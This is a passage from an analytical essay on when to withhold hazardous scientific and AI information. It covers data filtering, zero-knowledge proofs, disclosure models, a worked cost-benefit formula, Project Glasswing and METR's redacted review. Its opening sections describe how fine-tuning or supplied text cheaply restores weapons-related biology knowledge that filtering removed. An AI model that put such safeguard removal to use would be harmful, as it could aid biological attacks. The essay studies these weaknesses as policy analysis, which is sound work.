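The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology related to weapons, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

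Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing. The attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to run the training, which would stop some people but not a competent team. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, later made filtering harder to undo. They filtered out medical text and also trained the model to be bad at predicting it. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. If that factor applied to the $50 attack, which nobody has shown, the attack would still cost only about $1,000.

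Users can also get round filtering without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A model that was never trained on the cattle paper can therefore still explain it to someone who pastes it in. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this user could have read the paper directly, so the model adds less. It might still help a lot if the user could find the paper but not understand it. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using the summaries, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

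This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train the model on filtered data and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. The model would then give its full help to a vaccine researcher but not to a stranger. However, the company would have to decide whom to trust, which brings back the problems of managed access.

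Outsiders can check a filter only if its maker explains it. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models. They found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. An outsider could not tell from such statements whether a filter had removed the dangerous material, or how much ordinary virology it had removed as well.

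Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of those proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. In one test of the largest model, a single viral family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the loss, while some other families showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which were already public, restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in that model.

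The researchers recognised that this result was itself an information hazard, since readers learn from it that a common safeguard is cheap to remove. They published the result and described their methods in detail, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. This denies attackers a finished product, but it also means that critics who want to check the work must repeat the expensive training.

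Public data made the filter easy to undo, so some scientists propose restricting the data. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues described five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* explains that most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would cover new data connecting a virus's genes to properties such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support, because their models learned little about a missing viral family from the families they were trained on. Crook was also a senior author of that study.

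Graded data controls would be harder for an attacker to undo than filtering, but they would restrict people as well as models. The strictest levels are meant to cover data like the mutations that bird flu laboratories wanted in 2012. A surveillance laboratory would again have to apply for access, possibly during an outbreak, when each day of delay could lead to more deaths. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this tension and point to health databases that already give approved researchers access to private medical records, which suggests that the system is feasible when there is time to set it up in advance.

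### Proof without disclosure

Sometimes a reviewer needs to know only whether a particular claim is true. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets her verify the claim without learning anything else.

Suppose Alice has two closed cups, each holding 37 marbles. She wants to convince Bob that the cups hold the same number without revealing that number. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two bags. Bob decides which cup goes with which bag, and Alice pours each cup into its bag without letting him see the marbles. Bob then counts the marbles in each bag and finds 100 in both.

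If the cups held different numbers, Alice could prepare a bag to match each cup, but Bob would pair them wrongly half the time and get a total other than 100. If they repeated the test ten times with freshly prepared bags, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of fooling him every time. When Alice is honest, the only total Bob sees is 100, which he could have predicted beforehand, so he learns that the numbers match but nothing about what they are.

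The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied this idea to disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show inspectors that they are real, but it doesn't want the inspectors to learn how its weapons work. Measuring a warhead and hiding the result inside a computer requires both sides to trust the computer. Glaser and his colleagues proposed a test that never records the secret.

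In their scheme, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so an ordinary set of detectors would record a picture of the design. The host country therefore loads the detectors beforehand with the reverse of that picture, as Alice did with her bags. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, so the inspectors see a uniform result. They choose at random which loaded detectors to use on the warhead under inspection and which on a reference warhead, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake. Calculations for a test object showed that the method could detect missing or substituted material.

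The inspectors learn only that the two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, an identical fake will pass. The inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference themselves, for example from missiles in service, where a country would be reluctant to keep fakes. If the host loads the detectors wrongly, the errors in the picture could reveal something about the warhead's design.

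Biologists use a related method to keep a list of dangerous sequences secret. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019 to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The software encrypts both the customer's order and the list of hazards before comparing them. The customer's designs stay private, and nobody can use the list as a guide to dangerous sequences. Scientists can't read the list to look for mistakes, but they can submit test sequences and see which ones the software catches, which is roughly how the Microsoft-led team found its gap. An attacker could try the same thing, so the operator may need to limit who can run such tests.

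Zero-knowledge proofs work best when both sides can agree in advance on an exact question, but much of what reviewers contribute comes from questions nobody had thought to ask. The cattle laboratory might prove that its unpublished data support its conclusion, but reviewers could not tell from the proof whether the data came from a spoiled batch of vaccine. Other researchers also could not use the proof to develop a better vaccine, because it would not contain the alteration.

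## Putting both effects into one calculation

Few holders of hazardous information can prove their claims without disclosing anything, so most have to decide how much scrutiny to give up to prevent misuse. Several scholars have modelled that decision to explain when disclosure does more good than harm, but their models don't specify how large the harm from misuse must be to justify a restriction. A simple formula can give a rough estimate.

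### Programmers and soldiers

In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He started from two slogans that can't both be right in every case. One is the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". The other is the programmers' saying that there is "no security through obscurity", because strangers who examine a system will find weaknesses that its makers can then fix. Disclosure mostly helps the defenders of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but it mostly helps the attackers of a military base, because the army knows who its defenders are and can order them to make improvements without telling anyone else. In other cases, disclosure helps both sides a lot, or neither.

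*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire, explains the difference with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones will learn to walk round it. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from trying, or can't share what they learn. Soldiers die storming a fort, but a hacker can probe a company's network thousands of times from home and post the results online. A hidden camera stays useful longer than the pit because intruders can pass it repeatedly without discovering it.

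Scientific secrets fall somewhere between the fort and the network, because a hostile laboratory can run many experiments, but each may take weeks of skilled work.

Cryptographers keep secrets too, as Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* pointed out in reply to Swire. They prefer secret keys to secret methods because they can replace a stolen key and calculate how hard a random one is to guess. But if a dangerous finding leaks, such as the alteration that defeats a cattle vaccine, the laboratory can't replace it. Nor can anyone calculate how long a rival would need to discover it independently.

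*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised Swire's model but called it "semi-mathematical" because it ranks the factors only as high or low. Such rankings can't settle cases where disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders, as it often does in biology. Disclosure gives attackers some help even in software. The study *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure.

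### A race to find weak points

Shapiro and Siegel treat the problem as a race between a government and a terrorist group to find weak points, which the government wants to defend and the terrorists want to attack. Releasing general information, such as data about the electricity grid, speeds up both searches. The terrorists can keep looking for a better target, but searching costs them money and gives the government time to fix weak points they might have attacked. At some point they do better to attack the best target they have found.

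If the government finds and fixes weak points much faster than the terrorists find them, the terrorists have no reason to search for long, so they attack early and rarely hit anything important. If the terrorists are much faster, any release makes matters worse. Between these extremes, the benefit of release grows with society's advantage over the terrorists in using the information. Shapiro and Siegel think this advantage is usually large, because small underground groups can do almost no research. Larger groups with a safe haven, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s, can do more.

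One of their examples is an American border programme that checks visitors' fingerprints. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used performance data from a government website to show that terrorists could evade the checks by making their prints harder to read. They also found that scanning more fingers when the prints were poor would remedy this, even against terrorists who knew exactly how the system operated. The programme's managers had never thought of the weakness, so they would not have known to consult an expert about it in confidence.

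When a government already knows about a weak point, publishing it makes terrorists more likely to know about it, but may also make an attack less likely to succeed. In an invented example, terrorists have an 80% chance of already knowing about a badly guarded chemical plant, and if they know, they attack it with a 50% chance of success. Publication makes them certain to know, but it also embarrasses the owner into improvements that cut an attack's chance of success to 30%. The overall chance of a successful attack falls from 40% to 30%. If the terrorists had only a 20% chance of knowing beforehand, publication would raise the overall chance from 10% to 30%.

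Shapiro and Siegel would therefore be more willing to discuss the trains that carry dangerous chemicals past the US Capitol, which anyone can observe, than a class of explosives that airport detectors miss. They add that protecting one target may send attackers to another, so a government can't always judge each release of information separately.

Much of Shapiro and Siegel's case for openness rests on the idea that many outside analysts will find more solutions. Smith, Mansfield and Klaiber (2010), in *Do Citizens Want the Truth about Terrorist Threats Regardless of the Consequences?*, point out that this idea is not part of the formal model. Shapiro and Siegel assume that society uses information well, so a holder of hazardous information still has to estimate how much any additional reviewers would find.

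### Whether anyone can fix the problem

Finding a weakness helps only if someone can then do something about it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore consider how many more people would work on a solution after disclosure, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution would be to spread.

Software does well on all of these. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. But attackers may be faster. SC World's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* reports that in December 2025 attackers used published demonstration code for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours, before those organisations could install a fix.

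Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that he had followed the customs of computer security, where fixes are easy.

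Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing how to make one may do little for defence. Social habits can be just as hard to change. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can use it too. The makers of Grover, a program that wrote fake news articles, found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

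Publicity sometimes makes companies adopt a known fix that they had not wanted to pay for. American electricity companies kept no spares for many custom-built transformers, although replacing one could take months. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the industry took stockpiling seriously only after many articles had drawn attention to the danger.

### The formula

The misuse that a restriction prevents depends on who the attackers are. For each attacker, multiply the chance that he would otherwise lack the information, the chance that he could use it, and the chance that an attack turns on it, meaning that he tries one and the information decides whether it succeeds. Then add up the results for all attackers and multiply by M, the harm an attack would do:

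Misuse prevented = M × the sum over attackers of P(lacks it otherwise) × P(can use it) × P(an attack turns on it)

The scrutiny lost depends on the chance f that the information contains a flaw, the harm L of missing it, and the chance R that reviewers find it:

Scrutiny lost = f × [R(open) − R(closed)] × L

A restriction is worthwhile when it prevents more harm from misuse than it causes by reducing scrutiny. If each of n reviewers independently has a chance r of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is R = 1 − (1 − r)^n. L should include only harm that somebody could prevent after learning of the flaw. The calculations of misuse prevented and scrutiny lost have to cover the same period.

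Suppose an institute has written a report on handling a dangerous virus. The report would help some attackers, and its safety procedures might contain a serious mistake. The institute is worried about three possible attackers, for whom it makes these invented estimates:

| Attacker | Lacks it otherwise | Can use it | An attack turns on it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
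| Group | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Novice | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

The products add up to 0.00185, so keeping the report secret prevents expected harm of 0.00185 × M.

The institute also thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious mistake, and that each reviewer would have a 5% chance of noticing it. If it publishes the report, 20 people will review it closely, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them would notice a mistake. If it keeps the report secret, only two of its own staff will review it, and the chance is just under 10%. Secrecy therefore lowers the chance of noticing a mistake by 54 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.54 × L, or about 0.054 × L.

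Dividing 0.054 by 0.00185 gives about 29, so the institute should keep the report secret only if an attack would do more than about 29 times as much harm as the mistake. If the mistake would lead to an accident costing $10 million, the attack would have to cost more than about $290 million to justify secrecy. A deliberate epidemic could easily cost that much, but an attack that closed one building for a week probably would not.

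The institute could instead show the report to three outsiders with security clearances, making five reviewers in all. Their chance of finding the mistake is 23%, so less scrutiny is lost than if only the institute's two staff saw the report. On these figures, this managed access is better than publication if M exceeds about 22 times L. Compared with keeping the report to the two staff, adding the outsiders raises the chance of finding the mistake by 13 percentage points. If each outsider has a 1% chance of leaking the report, together they add about 3% of the misuse that publication would cause. Including them is worthwhile unless M is more than about 230 times L, when complete secrecy is best.

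### Changing the estimates

The state and the group add equally to the danger. The state's contribution is limited because it probably has the information already, and the group's because it probably can't use it. A team in the Goldilocks zone, with even chances of lacking the information and of being able to use it, would add 0.0025 if its third figure were also 0.01, more than the other three attackers combined. Including such a team would lower the threshold from 29 to about 12.5, so overlooking one attacker can change the result more than misjudging another.

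One novice hardly affects the result, but a hundred would add 0.005. Together with the state and the group, they would lower the threshold to 8. Novices may also do less damage than a state, in which case each attacker needs a separate value of M. Uplift trials give some evidence of who can use the information, but much less of how often an attack would depend on it, because that is also affected by what attackers want.

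The threshold is proportional to the chance of a flaw. If careful checking has reduced that chance from 10% to 1%, the threshold falls to about 3. It falls by the same amount if the chance stays at 10% but only one flaw in ten has a workable fix, because L is then a tenth as large. This is how the calculation accounts for the defenders' side of Shevlane and Dafoe's argument.

Publication adds most when a flaw is hard enough for a few insiders to miss but easy enough for a larger group to catch. The threshold is highest, at about 38, when each reviewer has a 12% chance of spotting the flaw. At 1% it is about 9, because even 20 people will probably miss the flaw. At 50% it is about 14, because the two insiders would probably find the flaw by themselves.

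### When reviewers miss the same things

The calculation has treated reviewers as independent, but people with the same training often miss the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the mistake lies in a method all 20 reviewers trust, in which case none of them will notice it. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance of finding it. Each reviewer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 finds the mistake drops from 64% to 44%, and the threshold falls to about 19.

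In a more extreme case, only one mistake in ten is visible to anybody, and each reviewer has an even chance of seeing a visible one. Two insiders would find three-quarters of the mistakes that 20 people would find, and the threshold would be only 1.4. Counting reviewers without considering how alike they are can thus greatly exaggerate the value of publication.

Shared blind spots can also strengthen the case for publication if only the insiders have them. If the institute's two employees would never question their director's favourite procedure, secrecy leaves no chance of finding a mistake in it. The 18 outsiders would still have a 60% chance of finding it after publication, so the threshold would rise to about 33.

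The quality of reviewers can matter as much as their number. Five independent reviewers who each have a 19% chance of finding the mistake are slightly more likely to catch it than 20 who each have a 5% chance. Managed access could therefore bring as much scrutiny as publication if the institute knows whom to ask and the five have enough time, the raw data and freedom to disagree.

### Catastrophes and second thoughts

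For most reports, the worst case is much worse than the likely one. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an attack would do 10 times as much harm as the mistake, and a 1% chance that it would start a pandemic doing 10,000 times as much. The average is about 110 times, so the institute should keep the report secret. If the chance of a pandemic is 0.1% instead, the average is only about 20 times, and the institute should publish. The decision depends on which of these two chances is right, and nobody has seen enough comparable attacks to tell.

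Missing a flaw can be catastrophic, just as misuse can, so the possibility of a catastrophe doesn't by itself justify secrecy. If the mistake in the report would also mislead vaccine makers, a pandemic could kill people whom a correct report would have saved. The institute has to include the worst cases in both M and L, because including them in only one would predetermine the answer.

Because the institute can't take back a published report, it has a reason to wait if it might soon learn more. Suppose it thinks M is equally likely to be 5 or 45 times L. The average is 25 times, slightly below the threshold of 29, so publishing at once has a small expected benefit of about 0.008 × L. If the institute first finds out which value is right and publishes only if M is the lower value, the expected benefit is about 0.023 × L, nearly three times as much. Waiting is better unless the delay would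 destroy more than about 60% of that benefit.

Waiting to publish helps only if somebody uses the time, as the Microsoft-led team did to develop fixes for DNA screening. Delay can also cause permanent harm, because a technician who follows the mistaken procedure in the meantime may die.

### When one person can decide for everyone

Even people who weigh the consequences sensibly can collectively publish too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine people who all want the common good but make random errors in judging whether an action would serve it. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group, which is the *unilateralist's curse*. In the paper's model, if four people can each take an action and each has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that it goes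 ahead is about 50%.

If N people each have a chance p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of N reviewers spots a mistake, with p as each reviewer's chance of spotting it. If twenty reviewers each have a 5% chance of spotting a mistake and a 5% chance of wrongly releasing the report, there is a 64% chance that the mistake is found and a 64% chance that the report gets out. Adding reviewers therefore improves scrutiny but also makes it more likely that one of them will release the report against the others' judgment.

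Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one worked example, someone deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is positive, but each of four people should act only if their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the errors. A scientist who thinks M is 25 times L, just below the threshold for publication, should therefore hesitate if several equally informed colleagues have chosen to stay silent.

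The same bias can favour secrecy when any one person can block a release. If five offices must all approve a document, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a document that should be released has a 41% chance of staying secret. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A majority vote reduces the bias in either direction.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a case that is awkward for their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They admit it is not clear that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm, an admission that the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. In the principle's defence, they say that people may remember successful mavericks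 better than harmful ones, and that a fair vote in Ellsberg's case might have included outsiders.

The choice of voters matters especially for secrets, because the organisation holding a secret usually decides who may see it. A vote among the people it picks can correct one member's poor estimate of the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that the public benefits from the secrecy, particularly if the secret would embarrass the organisation.

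### Who supplies the numbers

The person deciding may not suffer both kinds of harm. Swire gives the example of a software company with no competitors, which would lose $100 by revealing how its security works. Each of its 100 customers would save $10, so disclosure would benefit society by a net $900, but the company has a reason to refuse. Swire thinks government agencies have even stronger reasons to hide too much, because they don't have to compete for customers. An official who considers only a tenth of the harm from a missed flaw would restrict the report on the virus once M reached 3 times L, instead of 29 times.

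Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 homeland security officials suggests that such incentives matter. Of these officials, 53% thought a political backlash was "very likely" if they released information about a vulnerability and someone then attacked it, and 40% gave this risk "a lot" of weight. Most had seen secrecy increase since 2000, but 60% thought the changes in information control had reduced safety or made no difference to it.

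The officials' other answers make the increase harder to justify. 97% said governments were spending more on protection, and 79% said terrorists knew more about possible targets. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, both changes favour openness, because defenders can do more with information and attackers learn less from it. About 91% also thought independent analysis might help reduce a vulnerability. Either officials were not weighing the effects as they should under the model, or their fear of blame outweighed their concern for security.

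The survey can't show which explanation is right. Its respondents were self-selected alumni of a training centre for security officials, and they described general trends and an unspecified vulnerability. Some of the secrets they kept may have been worth keeping.

Officials can also go wrong by treating safety as the only thing the public values, and the formula does not include a right to know. Smith and colleagues asked residents of large American cities whether the government should keep details of terrorist threats secret, warning them that disclosure might weaken future protection. More than 80% rejected secrecy about plots against commercial airlines, though respondents were more willing to accept it for threats to the financial system.

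Even an honest holder may overestimate M, as the California researchers did when they believed that no antitoxin worked against their botulinum toxin. The estimate therefore needs separate review, preferably before the decision and by people outside the organisation that made the finding.

A holder that can't publish its report could still publish its estimates. Outsiders might recognise that a supposed secret was already in print, or that the estimates left out an obvious attacker. They could not check everything from the estimates, since testing an antitoxin, for example, requires the toxin. Detailed estimates could also reveal to attackers which methods experts fear most, so for the most dangerous findings the holder may have to show the estimates only to cleared reviewers.

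## AI companies that withhold models and safety evidence

When an AI company withholds a capable model, the method behind it, or evidence about its safety, it usually estimates the danger of release itself, and it also has a product to sell. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model named Claude Mythos Preview from the public but published 244 pages about its abilities and risks. This was the first such document it had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In November, after letting outside evaluators study its research records, Anthropic cut most of the evidence they found most informative from their public report.

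Withholding a model denies attackers a tool, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the company's tests. Withholding a training method mainly hinders other developers. Reviewers often don't need it, because they can test a finished model without knowing how the company trained it. Safety evidence is usually of little use to an attacker, except where it reveals how a safeguard fails. Publishing a staff survey, for example, wouldn't help anyone break into a computer, but if the company withholds it, reviewers have to rely on the company's account of what staff said.

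### Misuse, rivals and profit

Companies give three main reasons for withholding models and safety evidence, and each needs different treatment in the calculation. If the reason is to prevent misuse, the formula for misuse prevented applies directly.

A company may also fear that other developers would use the information to build powerful models sooner, leaving everyone less time to make them safe. Because these developers are not attackers, the harm depends on how careful they are and on what the company does with its lead. Keeping them behind may make the world safer if the company uses the extra time to test its models more thoroughly. But if it races ahead, secrecy affects which company first builds a dangerous model more than it affects when that happens.

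A company will want to give its commercial advantage much more weight than it deserves. Suppose publishing a training method would cost its owner $200 million in profit, all of which would go to rivals and their customers. Society would lose nothing directly, though companies would have less reason to pay for research if they could never keep the results to themselves. If publication also added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss to society would be $100 million.

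A decision can serve both safety and profit. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, more securely. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Amodei's stated reasons could still be true, so outsiders can't infer a company's motive from whether a decision cost it money.

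### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The project started with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

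This managed access to a tool suited the problem fairly well, because a modest number of companies make much of the software that everyone uses. But those companies were not ideal independent reviewers of Anthropic's claims. Amazon and Google, for example, had invested heavily in Anthropic. A talented researcher without an invitation could read the 244 pages but could not test the model.

Opinion outside the programme was divided. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the industry needed time to prepare. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users wondered whether the announcement was marketing and recalled OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. One sceptic suggested that the model might be extremely expensive to run, which would give a company a reason other than safety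 to limit access.

In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that the announcement was only marketing. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was in practice at finding flaws.

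Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find and fix them. The public evidence therefore supported Anthropic's reason for withholding the model better than it supported the expected benefits of Glasswing. A good test of those benefits would be to run Mythos and older tools on the same programs and compare what they found, but only people with access to the model could do that.

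### What the delay bought

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It announced in "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Glasswing's partners therefore had nine weeks before the public got a comparable model.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, used the ledger to criticise the programme in Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 had been made public and only 217 were marked as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected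 19 of 34 published reports.

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the findings. It is fairer to compare them with the flaws reported to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had reported a further 4,866 flaws that were not yet marked as fixed. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about, which is still low.

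Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and thought only part of it was justified. The ledger covers only open-source software, so if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly repairs it, the repair does not appear there. Large companies have paid engineers and can send updates to customers, so this hidden part of the programme may well have been the most successful, but outsiders cannot check.

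Open-source software seems to have benefited little from the nine weeks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in early September, three months after Fable 5 came out. Even if all of them had been made before the release, most of the flaws Anthropic had found would still have been unfixed. Anthropic's ledger may miss some fixes, since the company had not updated it between May and September. But VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes over the next two months, while the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000.

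Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that many partners were using Mythos to write patches. But AI-written patches need careful checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did, and few patches met that standard. These models are no longer the best available, and routine flaws are presumably easier to fix. Still, the results help explain why repairs did not keep up as flaws were found faster.

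Garrity found two duplicates in September, and VulnCheck found 1,654 in November. If most are flaws that someone else had already reported, other people were finding many of the same weaknesses, and withholding Mythos protected less than the totals suggest. But some may be cases where Anthropic reported the same flaw twice.

If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers might have matched it by about November, so Anthropic could have gained perhaps five months by restricting it for longer. At the repair rate recorded in the autumn, maintainers would have fixed only a few dozen more security holes in open-source software in that time. Paying for more maintainers would probably have done more good than a longer delay.

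### METR's redacted assessment

Anthropic's other major restriction that year was on evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help build better models, their abilities may grow faster than companies can test them or governments can respond.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic to study how fast it was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

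METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. One source for the estimate was an index combining many tests, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

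METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

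Anthropic has thus given two of the three reasons for the same redactions. The fear of helping rivals is at least plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from different stages of training and the amount of computing that Anthropic devoted to each area. A rival could use these to learn which investments had succeeded, without learning any particular technique. The Smyth Report similarly helped Soviet engineers by showing them which methods had worked. Rivals slightly behind Anthropic would probably gain the most, since its closest competitors have run many such experiments themselves.

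### What readers can no longer check

METR reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A shortage of computing power or good research ideas could slow progress. An economist or an engineer at a chip company might recognise a limit that METR missed, but they cannot look for one without the analysis.

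METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. The METR team did not reach a unanimous view. More reviewers are especially useful here, because the most likely error is one of judgment, and people with different training would judge differently. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

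Withholding models also distorts the public evidence, so an outsider could analyse the public scores correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

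Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as before, and warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The warning was candid, but Anthropic still chose which measures to publish.

### What METR's access achieved

METR's access still revealed information that the public would not otherwise have learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference in emphasis.

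METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing suggests that METR's review may have had some influence, though Anthropic's own forecasts could have led to the same statement.

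In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR found a smaller mistake. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when it summarised a staff survey for its February risk report. METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. Someone reading only the summary could have criticised the survey's size but could hardly have discovered the missing answer.

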